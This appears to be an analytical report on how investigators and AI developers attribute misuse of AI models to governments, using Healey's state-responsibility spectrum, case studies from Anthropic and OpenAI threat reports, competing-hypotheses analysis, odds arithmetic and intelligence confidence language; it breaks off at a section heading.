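An account that is active during Moscow office hours probably belongs to someone who works there, but the employer could be a ministry, a marketing agency or a bank. Even investigators who know an operator's city, profession and university may not know whether a government is responsible for the work. Responsibility depends on what officials did, such as signing a contract or choosing a target, and an AI developer usually learns about this only if the operator mentions it.

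### Kinds of tie to a state

A government may simply tolerate hackers or propagandists who work from its territory. An operator may share the government's aims, with or without its encouragement. The government may also pay the operator as a contractor, employ them, or direct a particular operation. These ties can overlap, since a contractor may get detailed orders and a government employee may earn money on the side.

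Jason Healey, an American specialist in cyber conflict, proposed a finer scale in *Beyond Attribution* (2012), a paper for the Atlantic Council think tank. He argued that policymakers often need to know which government to blame for an attack more than who typed the commands. His spectrum has ten categories. The last column below addresses a separate question, whether international law would likely treat the attack as the state's own act.

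| Healey's category | What the government does | Legally the state's act? |
|---|---|---|
| State-prohibited | Helps to stop an attack by others | No |
| State-prohibited-but-inadequate | Tries to stop it but can't | No |
| State-ignored | Knows about it and does nothing | No, though the inaction may itself be unlawful |
| State-encouraged | Encourages the attackers as a matter of policy | Probably not |
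| State-shaped | Gives the attackers some support | Probably not |
| State-coordinated | Suggests details, such as targets or timing | Depends on how much control it has |
| State-ordered | Directs others to attack on its behalf | Yes |
| State-rogue-conducted | Loses control of its own cyber forces, which attack | Yes, if they act in an official capacity |
| State-executed | Attacks with its own forces | Yes |
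| State-integrated | Combines its own forces with outsiders under its direction | Yes |

Under international law, a private person's conduct counts as a state's if the person carries it out on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. This test is in Article 8 of the articles on state responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The International Court of Justice has set a high bar for control. In 1986, it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not hold the United States responsible for the contras' abuses because the evidence did not show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, funding a propaganda firm would not make every campaign by the firm an act of the government.

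AI developers don't claim to apply this test. "State-sponsored" has no fixed legal meaning, and writers use it for anything from some support to direct orders. "Aligned with" is a weaker claim, and it doesn't correspond to any level on Healey's scale because it describes the operator's aims, not the government's actions. A government could even be trying to stop a group that shares its aims.

### Three operators whom Anthropic partly identified

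Anthropic learned that one of the two students behind GTG-10007, the hacking campaign in Changsha, had been an intern at Sangfor, a Chinese security company, and was interviewing at another, QiAnXin. The group targeted about 50 organisations, and some of its work would suit an intelligence agency. It scouted government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia, and its automated agents collected foreign military doctrine and US military contract notices. Another program summarised the material in the style of an intelligence report and sent digests to a distribution portal, which suggests that someone other than the operators was reading them.

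But the operators confined their hands-on intrusions to victims in China, which is hard to explain if their only customer was a foreign intelligence service. They may have been practising on local companies or stealing data to sell. A domestic security agency may also have wanted access to those companies. The students could have done the foreign reconnaissance for one customer and the intrusions for another, or for themselves.

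Anthropic called GTG-10007 an espionage operation and said the material it collected was "aligned with state intelligence priorities". These phrases describe the activity and who would value the results, but they don't identify a sponsor. The evidence fits most of Healey's scale, from a government that ignored the group to one that gave it orders. The most useful additional evidence would show who had access to the portal and who chose the foreign networks.

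The freelance Russian drone team GTG-27005 was building a swarm of explosive drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. The team named as funders the Ministry of Defence and two state-backed programmes for new technology, the Advanced Research Foundation and the National Technology Initiative. Anthropic could not verify these claims. It found ties to a regional university but judged the team "not a Russian state entity".

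The team's accounts support that judgement, since eight of the nine did only ordinary freelance work. But the judgement rules out only that the team was part of the state, and freelancers can have a ministry as a customer. If the funding claims were true, the government was supporting the work, and if the ministry specified what the drones should do, it ordered the work. But a team looking for customers or investors has a reason to exaggerate its official backing. The university tie is weak evidence of government involvement, because many people at Russian universities have nothing to do with weapons.

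In GTG-50027, the operator was again an outsider, but the state's role was much clearer. A single subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can match people against the national biometric registry. Few private customers could get such access, so the product is good evidence that the customer was a government.

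Malian law requires a court order to disclose certain surveillance records. The consultant had Claude remove the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes a dossier on any phone number. Anthropic did not say whether the agency requested this or the consultant decided on it alone. The answer affects who is responsible for the design, but it matters less for the surveillance, which is the state's own act when an intelligence service uses the platform, whoever wrote the software. Banning the consultant did not stop the surveillance, because the platform runs locally on other AI models.

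### A government customer may not have ordered the job

Contractors usually have several customers, so investigators need to connect the government to the particular work. In another Russian case, GTG-27006, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used one Claude account to buy goods with both civilian and military uses. The manager's briefings explained how to evade European export controls by routing the goods through a third country. The manager cited contracts with Russian government and defence customers for some orders, but Anthropic could not confirm that the final customer for other orders had any connection to the government or the defence industry.

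The same problem arises in the campaign against American data centres, the subject of OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026). The technology company behind it had provincial governments as clients, and Fox 5 NY's *How China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to sway Americans on 2 issues* describes this as consistent with a commercial sector that can promote the Communist Party's priorities. But a Chinese province has no obvious reason to oppose data centres in the United States. A different client may have paid for the campaign, or the company may have been showing what it could do in order to win more government work.

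Evidence of specific instructions is much stronger. Anthropic found that the Iranian units building tools for the Arman case-management system had responded to assignments from senior government officials. The units also vetted candidates for official positions on the government's behalf. A company might imitate a government report to impress a client, but it would have little reason to vet candidates unless the government had asked it to.

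### OpenAI's wording in three Russian cases

OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes the operation that returned after a ban and wrote video prompts for other companies' models. The operation ran websites that posed as news outlets in Africa and the UK. Its French articles praised Russia's role in Africa, and its English articles criticised Ukraine. OpenAI traced the operators to Russia and thought their work was "consistent with an operation run by a marketing company". They had also produced promotional material for what looked like Russian businesses, including advertisements for unlicensed online gambling, which a state propaganda office would be unlikely to need.

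"Consistent with" means the evidence fits a marketing company but may also fit other explanations. For example, employees of a state body could have been writing advertisements on the side. Even if the operator was a marketing company, its client could have been a ministry or a businessman hoping to please one.

VIGINUM, the French agency that investigates foreign interference online, and independent researchers found that the operation's apparent partnerships with British websites were probably fictional. The operators had exploited technical flaws to add material to the sites without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI therefore lowered its rating of the operation's impact, but it cited no outside finding about who had paid for the work.

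In the Burke Institute case, OpenAI said the accounts very likely originated in Russia but did not suggest what kind of organisation was behind them. The operators prompted in Russian and told ChatGPT to remove linguistic clues to their origin. They promoted the International Burke Institute, the supposed Israeli research body, and its "sovereignty index", which favoured Russia. One operator repeatedly asked for Russian-language summaries of activity on Telegram channels whose logos they had made. Those summaries could have been for a boss, a client or the operator's own use.

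This evidence concerns the people promoting the institute, who may not be the people who ran it. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes the institute as arguing that third parties citing its work was not evidence of "cooperation, coordination, funding, or a common underlying purpose". That is fair in general, since anyone can promote a think tank's website. However, OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong authors' names. Another text called Germany's "traffic-light" government the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for traffic light found in Russian and several other Slavic languages, which suggests that someone had machine-translated a Slavic original. The copying is evidence of deception, but neither it nor the translated phrase shows that the Russian government was involved.

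Outside accounts did not go further on that question. Brandt, in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, called the operation "Russia-linked" and named no state sponsor, although she had previously directed the US government's centre on foreign influence. She reported that Meta had disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram, and that the operators had tried to place fabricated papers by invented authors on academic websites. Gridinsoft, a security company, accepted the terms "Russia-based" and "Russia-linked" in its blog post *OpenAI Exposes Russian Influence Campaign Behind Fake Think Tank*, but said the disclosed evidence did not by itself establish government direction.

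The third case, which OpenAI named "Dark Clark", included more evidence of an organisation. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. They also used a fake persona, "Mia Clark", to control a research body called the Social Research Center. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation*, adds that they hired researchers in Latin America, paid their salaries and published more than 60 articles through the centre. The researchers apparently did not know they were working for Russians. In Peru, the operators posed as education officials and told schools to hold events for use in propaganda against Ukraine.

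A superior and a payroll suggest an established organisation rather than a few volunteers. But the superior could have been a company manager, a paying client or an intelligence officer. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that OpenAI did not attribute the campaign to a specific group but saw possible connections to Politology, the Wagner successor.

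Besides asking ChatGPT about Politology, the operators claimed credit for activities that others had already linked to it. These included a false story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs, and graffiti against him in Buenos Aires. These claims would be strong evidence of a link to Politology if the operators' reports were reliable, but according to Lautman, OpenAI found that in some of them the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had no part in. OpenAI could not determine whether one organisation was behind both the operators' activity and the activity linked to Politology.

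Outside researchers had reported much more about who controls Politology. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a network of investigative journalists, and its partners used leaked documents to report that the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had taken it over. They named SVR officers who helped run it and two companies that allegedly hid the agency's funding. In July, All Eyes on Wagner found invoices showing that Politology had paid for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions, but did not establish whether those accounts were connected to Dark Clark.

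Linking Dark Clark to the Russian state by this route requires both that Politology ran the operation and that the SVR ran Politology. If an analyst gives the first claim a 60% chance of being true, and the second a 90% chance if the first is true, the chance that both are true is 54%. Better evidence about the SVR could raise this to at most 60%, because the first claim would remain just as uncertain. Anthropic faced less doubt about Politology's role in the case of the radio station in the Central African Republic, where it linked the operator to Politology and called the operation "state-directed".

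### How press accounts add a state sponsor

News coverage of Dark Clark shows how easily an operation from a country can be reported as an operation by its government. Dubrovsky covered the case in *«Темная Кларк» Кремля* ("The Kremlin's 'Dark Clark'") for the Russian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, a broadcaster funded by the US government. The article's summary line attributes the operation to Russia's "special services", a term for intelligence and security agencies, and says they invented a female spy and turned ChatGPT into a digital secretary to set Ukraine and Latin America against each other. OpenAI had not attributed the operation to any intelligence agency. The SVR's reported control of Politology might explain the claim, but only if one assumes that Politology ran Dark Clark.

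This kind of change can happen in small steps. A report says that accounts originated in Russia, and a journalist shortens this to "a Russian operation". "Russian" can refer to the operators' location, nationality or government. Headlines then often use a country's name as shorthand for its government. The headline of Johnson's (2026) CyberScoop article, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, is an example, although OpenAI did not identify the people or organisations behind the Iranian accounts either. A reader who takes "Russia" to mean the Russian state may then assume that the agency that usually does such work was responsible.

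Developers' own wording can encourage readers to infer that a government is behind an operator. In a case about phishing emails, OpenAI (2025) said that the activity had hallmarks of operations "conducted to service PRC [People's Republic of China] intelligence requirements". These hallmarks, which included the use of Chinese and an interest in Taiwan's semiconductor industry, would fit an intelligence officer, a contractor or a freelancer hoping to sell what they found. But readers are most likely to remember the words "PRC intelligence".

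Short descriptions can still be accurate. The headline of Quiroz-Gutierrez's article on the Burke Institute called the accounts "pro-Russia" and their content "pro-Kremlin". Both terms describe the side the operators took, which anyone could check by reading the posts, rather than who employed them.

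## Weighing the evidence and stating confidence

Prompts in Chinese, activity during Chinese office hours and a list of Taiwanese targets all suggest a Chinese operator, but investigators still have to decide how strong this evidence is when taken together. They do better to list the plausible explanations first and then ask how likely each clue would be under each one. If they instead pick the likeliest explanation and count the clues that fit it, they may miss that the same clues fit another explanation just as well.

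### Comparing rival explanations

Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, turned this idea into a procedure called analysis of competing hypotheses, which he set out in the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). Dhami et al. (2019) describe it as one of the techniques that intelligence agencies adopted to help analysts avoid bias. It aims in particular at confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. SANS Internet Storm Center's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH part 1)* adapts the procedure for people who investigate hacking. It works roughly as follows:

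1. A group of analysts with different perspectives lists the possible explanations.
2. They list the evidence and arguments for and against each one, including their own assumptions.
3. They draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark whether each item is consistent with each explanation. They also rate how credible and relevant each item is.
4. They delete items that do not help to separate the explanations, and look for evidence that would.
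5. They try to disprove each explanation, and rank the explanations by how well they survive.
6. They check whether the result depends on one or two items that could be wrong.
7. They report their conclusions.

Heuer called evidence "diagnostic" if it helps distinguish between competing explanations. A fever is good evidence that someone is ill, but it doesn't help distinguish flu from malaria, because both cause it.

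The table below applies the method to GTG-14010, the operation to recruit informants among Uyghurs in Syria. The clues come from Anthropic, but the marks are only an illustration.

| Clue | State security officer | Contractor for state security | Private actor with no state customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator worked in Chinese | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The operator offered to pay for reports on Uyghur units in the Syrian army | Consistent | Consistent | Hard to explain |
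| The operator looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang | Consistent | Consistent | Very hard to explain |
| The operator formatted the results for someone else to read | Consistent | Consistent | Possible |
| The operator drafted bids and brochures for selling surveillance platforms to government bureaus | Hard to explain | Consistent | Consistent |

The first clue fits every explanation, so an analyst would delete it. The next two make a purely private operation unlikely. Only the last clue, the brochures, favors a contractor over a state security officer, and an officer with a side business could also have written them. The distinction depends on one kind of document, which probably explains why Anthropic had only low confidence that the operator was a contractor.

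The method compares only the explanations that investigators list. Heuer's chapter, *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, cites psychological research showing that people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities, so he recommended listing them as a group. For example, investigators who considered only governments as possible sponsors of LKM Company's 70 fake news sites would not have weighed the evidence for a commercial customer.

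This kind of table also treats unequal clues alike. "Hard to explain" might describe something that happens in one case in five or one in 5,000. Investigators need at least rough numbers to account for the difference.

### From clues to odds

Suppose investigators want to know whether an account cluster serves a particular government, state X. They start with a 10% chance that it does, or odds of 1 to 9 (all figures in this example are invented). For each clue, they estimate how likely they would be to see it if the cluster served X, and if it did not. They divide the first probability by the second and multiply the odds by the result.

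| Clue | Chance of seeing it if the cluster serves X | Chance if it does not | Ratio | Odds so far | Probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | – | – | – | 1:9 | 10% |
| Prompts in X's language | 90% | 18% | 5 | 5:9 | 36% |
| Activity during X's office hours | 75% | 25% | 3 | 15:9 | 63% |
| Targets of interest to X | 40% | 5% | 8 | 120:9 | 93% |

Together, the three clues make a fairly strong case, though none is very strong alone. The targets, the best of the three, would by themselves raise the probability from 10% to only 47%.

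The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If only 1% of similar clusters served X, the same three clues would give odds of 120 to 99, or a probability of about 55%. Investigators who mostly see state-linked cases may start with too high an estimate, because their colleagues have already filtered out the ordinary users.

The multiplication also assumes that each clue adds something new. But language and office hours may overlap, as they did in "Peer Review", because both suggest that the user lives in X. If the hours add nothing to the language, their ratio is 1 instead of 3, and the final odds are 40 to 9, or 82%. The right answer may lie in between, since some people who write X's language live abroad and the hours would help to exclude them. Outside reports can also be counted twice if several repeat a single source.

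A rival explanation that predicts the same evidence weakens the attribution much more. For example, a private contractor in X might pursue the same targets for a commercial client. Its staff would write the same language and work the same hours as government staff, so each ratio between the contractor and the government is 1, and none of the three clues helps to choose between them. The same applies when investigators know that the government is the customer but not whether its own staff did the work.

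Suppose the investigators start with a 10% chance that the cluster serves the government, a 10% chance that it belongs to such a contractor, and an 80% chance of anything else. Suppose also that the three clues together are 120 times as likely under either of the first two explanations as under the third. The government and the contractor would then each have about a 48% chance, and everything else about 3%. The investigators would have good reason to think the operator was in X, but the clues would not have helped them tell the government from the contractor.

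To distinguish a contractor from the government, analysts would need a different kind of evidence, such as a price list for several customers. If a contractor were ten times as likely as anyone else to have such a list, finding one would raise the probability of a contractor to 90% and lower that of the government to 9%. One sales document would therefore help more than another year of logins during office hours.

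### The layers of an attribution

Real investigators seldom have figures like these. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue that no technical routine can calculate or fully automate an attribution. The analysts they consulted, in interviews and group discussions, were unanimously sceptical of fixed checklists. Rid and Buchanan also warn that mathematical models can make an attribution look more precise than the evidence allows, or hide a lack of insight.

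The objection applies to the example above, because no investigator has a reliable record of how often clusters that serve a given government keep office hours. The final figure of 93% looks more exact than the guesses behind it. The arithmetic still helps investigators find the assumption that matters most. In the example, the assumption about the contractor matters more than the one about office hours.

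Rid and Buchanan divide attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts work out how an intrusion happened. On the operational layer, they combine these findings with other information, such as the political context, and develop competing explanations of what the attacker was doing. The strategic layer concerns who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow from one layer to the next, because technical questions often have concrete answers, while questions about motive and responsibility require more assumptions. More technical detail does not necessarily make the strategic answer more certain.

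The case of the two Iranian surveillance units, GTG-34007, shows how the layers differ. On the technical layer, Anthropic could establish that one unit had built a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times tool and collected people's identities from social networks. On the operational layer, it found that both units fed the same case-management system, Arman. Reading the extension's code would not settle the strategic question of which security agencies the units belonged to.

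Analysts do not have to work on the three layers in a fixed order. A political event may lead them to look for an intrusion before they have any technical sign of one, and a new technical detail may overturn an explanation that seemed settled.

Rid and Buchanan use "aperture" for the range of sources investigators can draw on, and consider a wide aperture especially important on the strategic layer. Their example is Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into US defence, energy and space agencies that came to light in 1998. The FBI's investigators were overwhelmed at first. In early 1999, the Defense Department joined them and added intercepted communications, human sources, and past aerial and satellite images of suspected buildings. Analysts checked the images for newly installed communications equipment. The investigators could then attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with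 reasonable certainty.

An AI developer has no spies or satellites. Partly for this reason, Rid and Buchanan thought that even highly capable private companies were worse placed to attribute attacks than states with strong intelligence agencies. But they were writing about investigators who had to infer motives from malicious code, which seldom reveals them. An AI developer may have the operator's own explanation of what the code is for. It sees a narrow range of activity, but that range includes conversations that an intelligence agency might have had to intercept.

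Identifying a person can connect the technical layer to the strategic one. In 2014, Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike was studying a hacker who used the name "cpyy", and registration records led him to a man called Chen Ping. An online photo album had a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats and of a building in Shanghai, which Hartley matched to the headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan found this convincing because several kinds of source agreed, but they reported that staff at FireEye and Kaspersky, another security company, were more sceptical of research into individuals.

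Preconceptions are a particular risk on the strategic layer. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who discover that a few local Shia activists carried out an attack. The investigators might assume that Iran ordered it, even if nothing connected the activists to Tehran. Similarly, an American company that finds Chinese-speaking hackers could assume, without evidence, that they work for the Chinese government. The best safeguard is for senior staff who did not do the original work to question it, ask for more detail and propose other explanations. If the stakes are high enough, a separate team can repeat the whole investigation.

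Such a team should also ask which clues an operator could have planted. Rid and Buchanan consider language and working hours easy to fake, so the possibility of a false flag should reduce the weight of both. In the odds example, lowering their ratios from 5 and 3 to 2 each would reduce the final probability from 93% to 78%.

### Probability and confidence

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees US intelligence agencies, sets standards for their analysts in *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203. The directive distinguishes the likelihood of something from the analyst's confidence in a judgement. Analysts express likelihood using one of seven bands, each with two equivalent terms.

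| Term | Equivalent term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, 93% and 82% are both "very likely", so counting the office hours twice in the example would not have changed the wording. Overlooking the contractor would have changed it, because 48% is only a "roughly even chance". An intelligence analyst who wrote that accounts "very likely originated in Russia", as OpenAI did in the Burke Institute case, would mean a probability of 80% to 95%. The directive does not bind private companies, so OpenAI may have had a different range in mind.

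Under the directive, confidence in a judgement may rest on the logic and evidence behind it, including the quantity and quality of the sources, and on how well the analysts understand the topic. Analysts could reach a 93% probability in two investigations, one based on 2,000 sessions and several independent records, the other on four sessions. They should have more confidence in the first estimate. They can also have high confidence in a moderate probability, just as someone who has examined a fair coin can be confident that the chance of heads is 50%.

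Likelihood and confidence are still related. A 2019 research paper on confidence levels (National Intelligence University, 2024) gives the example of a country, Sylvania, that may be about to invade its neighbour. An analyst can reasonably write that Sylvania "probably" will invade and, in a separate sentence, express moderate confidence in that judgement. It would be nonsensical to write that Sylvania "almost certainly" will invade and then express low confidence, because poor evidence cannot justify near-certainty.

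Directive 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since readers tend to confuse them. In ordinary speech, "I'm highly confident" means much the same as "it's very likely". Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a course text on US intelligence estimates, warns against treating the two as the same when reading the estimates.

The directive does not define high, moderate or low confidence. According to the National Intelligence University, the three levels came from the National Intelligence Council, which produces estimates for the intelligence agencies as a whole. Most agencies accepted the levels but disagreed on the criteria. All put most weight on source quality, and some also considered how many assumptions the analysts had made, how hard the question was and whether someone might be deceiving them. A high-confidence judgement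 should therefore rest on good sources and few untested assumptions, but two agencies could rate the same evidence differently.

The agencies have long had trouble with these ratings. Their badly wrong 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes included confidence levels without explaining them. In 2004, Congress required regular checks on how well analysts expressed uncertainty, and the first version of Directive 203 followed in 2007. By 2019, the university's researchers thought "moderate" had apparently become the default rating for most work. They asked whether the agencies should improve, replace or keep the levels.

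Saylor Academy describes a well-known problem in intelligence analysis, in which analysts become steadily more confident while their chances of being right stay about the same. An AI developer with hundreds of conversations from one account clearly faces this risk. The hundredth briefing in an official format adds almost nothing to the tenth as evidence of who employs the author, but the volume of material can make investigators more confident.

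### Anthropic's ratings in September 2026

In its September report, Anthropic rates its confidence as high, medium or low but does not define these levels. The table below gives the main ratings for state-linked cases and the exact claim each one covers. It also includes one case that Anthropic did not rate.

| Case | Claim | Confidence | Main published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-84002, a campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | UAE government officials had a link to the operation | High | An instruction file naming senior UAE officials as recipients; the operator's funding of the social media network |
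| GTG-34007, two Iranian surveillance units | The units had an association with Iranian paramilitary domestic security bodies | High | Assignments from senior officials; vetting of candidates for official posts; use of the Arman system |
| GTG-14022, briefings on Chinese dissidents | One actor was behind both account clusters | High | Shared infrastructure |
| GTG-14022 | The actor was a contractor with government clients, rather than a state body | Medium | Briefings in an official format, some of which recommended action that only a state could take |
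| GTG-14010, recruitment of informants in Syria | The actor was a contractor for Chinese state security, rather than a state security body | Low | Bids and brochures for selling surveillance platforms to government bureaus |
| GTG-17001, an anti-torpedo weapon | The actor had an association with a Chinese defence manufacturer | None given; no specific entity named | A weapon specification and a proposal of more than 200 pages, both in Chinese |

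The wording of the claim matters as much as the confidence rating. In GTG-84002, Anthropic had high confidence in a link to UAE officials, but it called the operation "UAE-directed" in the case heading, which is a stronger claim. Officials could be linked to an operation because they ordered it, paid for it or only received its reports.

The published details are good evidence that the operator was working for the UAE's benefit. The operator profiled 18 members of the European Parliament and prominent journalists, and compiled dossiers on United Nations (UN) investigators who had criticised the UAE's conduct in Sudan. The operator also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with restrictions to ensure neither speech mentioned the UAE. Internal reports described the apparent independence of about 300 fake influencer accounts as the network's "greatest strategic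 asset".

These details show less clearly whether the officials gave the orders. A consultant hoping for a contract might also address work to senior officials and hide whom it served. Such a consultant would be less likely to pay for a large network of fake accounts before finding a client, so the funding is some evidence of an existing arrangement. Evidence of where the operator got the money would be much better, but Anthropic did not publish any. It also could not confirm that the dossiers had reached their intended audiences.

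The public evidence is stronger in GTG-34007, where senior officials gave the units assignments. A person's file in Arman included their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and a tab headed "action". One of the two units had seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, and claimed to have monitored and profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. The unit may have exaggerated that figure, but few private organisations would have a use for a system like Arman.

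The claim in this case is also fairly modest. "Associated with" covers employees, contractors and volunteers, and Anthropic did not say which paramilitary or security body it meant. Anthropic would have needed more evidence to be equally confident that a named agency employed the operators. A broad claim rated high confidence may therefore have no better evidence behind it than a narrow claim rated medium confidence.

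In the GTG-14022 case, the shared infrastructure cannot show whether the actor was a company or a government office, and the other published evidence does not favour a contractor. The actor maintained an operating manual, and some of the briefings made recommendations for specific ministries. Government staff could have done all of this, and Anthropic thought the number of articles suggested a bureaucracy. Anthropic presumably had other reasons for preferring a contractor, but did not give them.

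Anthropic was less confident that the actor was a contractor in GTG-14010 than in GTG-14022, which is puzzling because in GTG-14010 it published sales documents, the kind of evidence that separates a contractor from a state body. It may have had better unpublished evidence in GTG-14022. It may also have thought that a state security service would normally keep the job of recruiting informants for its own officers, which would count against a contractor in GTG-14010. An outsider cannot tell whether either explanation is right.

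Anthropic's low confidence rating for the operator in Syria meant that it judged a contractor the better explanation but thought the basis for that judgement was weak. The rating could easily be misread as meaning that a contractor was unlikely. Anthropic gave no probability, so it could have had 55% or 75% in mind. In both contractor cases, it named the main alternative, a state body, as ODNI expects of intelligence analysts. ODNI also asks analysts to identify, where appropriate, what would change their judgement, which Anthropic did not do in either case.

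In GTG-17001, the user claimed to be an equipment manufacturer in the US defence sector, but the documents suggested otherwise. The user wanted a Chinese defence manufacturer to approve the specification, which would have let the work move on to certification and testing. Anthropic thought the proposal was for the Chinese navy. The user also had Anthropic's model play a hostile expert reviewer and criticise each draft, as someone preparing for a real review might.

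These documents show more clearly who was meant to read them than who wrote them. An engineer at the manufacturer might need approval from its managers, but so might a supplier or a research institute that wanted to partner with the manufacturer. More technical detail would not distinguish between these explanations, but an employee number or an internal email address might.

Most cases in the September report have no confidence rating. For example, Anthropic "assessed" that the user who built radar-jamming software was a researcher in China's defence industry. Account records and flagged content linked this user to Chinese research institutions, including the army's Academy of Military Sciences. This evidence is more specific than anything published about the torpedo case, but without a rating, readers cannot compare Anthropic's confidence here with the "high confidence" it expressed in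 the GTG-34007 case, or in November 2025 when it attributed GTG-1002 to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

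## Outside intelligence firms and the names of threat groups

An AI developer can read everything an operator typed without knowing that other investigators have followed the same operator for ten years. Security companies, social media platforms, journalists and rival AI developers hold that history. With their help, the developer can match an anonymous cluster to a known group, but it then relies on judgements it cannot fully check.

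### What outsiders can supply

Security companies collect phishing emails, malware and intrusion logs from thousands of customers. In October 2025, OpenAI banned a cluster of accounts used by Chinese speakers and found that at least one was registered with an email address that had reportedly sent phishing messages. OpenAI could make this connection only because outsiders had seen the messages.

Malware collections help in a similar way. Some of the code these users were writing resembled a program that the security company Volexity calls GOVERSHELL and another, Proofpoint, calls HealthKick. Without the companies' reports on that malware, OpenAI would have had nothing to compare the code with. Such matches are becoming weaker evidence, because many attackers now rent malware or share tools, according to Trend Micro's *APT Activity Roundup 2026* (2026).

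Outsiders may also know how a group behaved years earlier. A lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook, helped OpenAI find a Chinese influence operation that OpenAI named "Uncle Spam". The accounts asked ChatGPT for the best times to reach an American audience. That is an ordinary marketing question, but Meta had reported in 2022 that the same group usually posted during the Chinese working day, when most Americans were asleep. OpenAI could therefore see the question as a possible attempt to correct the group's poor timing.

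Outside researchers sometimes discover attackers' use of AI themselves. A bulletin from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service of the European Union's institutions, describes a likely Chinese campaign against government systems in Afghanistan, Thailand and Taiwan. Security researchers reported in July 2026 that the attackers were using Claude Code and DeepSeek.

### Microsoft's list and OpenAI's accounts

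Microsoft and OpenAI's joint disclosure of February 2024 relied on tracking done outside OpenAI. Microsoft was then following more than 300 threat groups, 160 of which it considered nation-state actors. It collected activity from infrastructure it had already tied to known groups and passed this to OpenAI, which looked for misuse of its models and closed the accounts. The two companies named five groups.

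| Microsoft's name | Tie to a state, according to Microsoft | Other firms' names | Some uses of OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forest Blizzard | Unit 26165 of Russian military intelligence (the GRU) | APT28, Fancy Bear | Research on satellites and radar |
| Emerald Sleet | North Korean, with no agency named | Kimsuky, Velvet Chollima | Finding experts on North Korea |
| Crimson Sandstorm | Probable connection to Iran's Revolutionary Guard | Tortoiseshell, Imperial Kitten, Yellow Liderc | Phishing emails, including one aimed at prominent feminists |
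| Charcoal Typhoon | Affiliated with the Chinese state | Aquatic Panda, ControlX, RedHotel, Bronze University | Scripts, translation and research on companies |
| Salmon Typhoon | Affiliated with the Chinese state | APT4, Maverick Panda | Questions about intelligence agencies and other hacking groups |

Little in the last column would identify a hacking group, since engineering students also ask about satellites and journalists also ask about intelligence agencies. The prompts showed what the users wanted from AI, but their probable identities came from Microsoft's records of their infrastructure. Neither company listed the servers involved or explained how closely the accounts matched them.

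Microsoft also promised to share data with the AI providers it notifies, so that they could "independently verify" its findings. A provider can verify that an account connected from a certain server, but to verify that the server belongs to Russian military intelligence, it would need the evidence behind Microsoft's conclusion, which may include years of confidential customer data.

Starting from known groups also limits what an investigation can find. This search would not have found a new group, or a known one using servers Microsoft had never seen.

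### Google's in-house team and Anthropic's labels

Google does not need a partner for this work because in 2022 it bought Mandiant, the company that had linked APT1 to the Chinese army. Mandiant's analysts now work in the Google Threat Intelligence Group with colleagues who track government-backed attacks on Google's users. The group's January 2025 report on the misuse of Gemini, Google's AI model, focused on hackers and propagandists the group already tracked.

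This arrangement avoids the delay and loss of detail that come with sharing information between companies. In principle, one team can compare a suspicious Gemini account with malware from a hacked company and phishing emails sent to Gmail users. But the analysts who defined a group may also decide whether a new account belongs to it, without an outside partner who might ask for their reasons.

Anthropic starts with the activity on its own service, gives the actor a GTG number, and compares the activity with public reporting where it can, so it does not have to assign a new operator to an existing group. However, the numbers seem to reflect a judgement about the actor's country. In the September 2026 report, most numbers for Chinese cases begin with 1, those for Russian cases with 2 and those for Iranian cases with 3, although the Russian operation in the Central African Republic is GTG-04001.

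A private label is of little use to other investigators until someone connects it to names they know. Malpedia, a public catalogue of malware and threat groups run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, lists Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) under GTG-1002 and the September report under 37 further labels. Anthropic's own usage also varies, as the September report mentions a previously reported group called "GTG-10002", presumably GTG-1002 from the year before.

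### Why one group has several names

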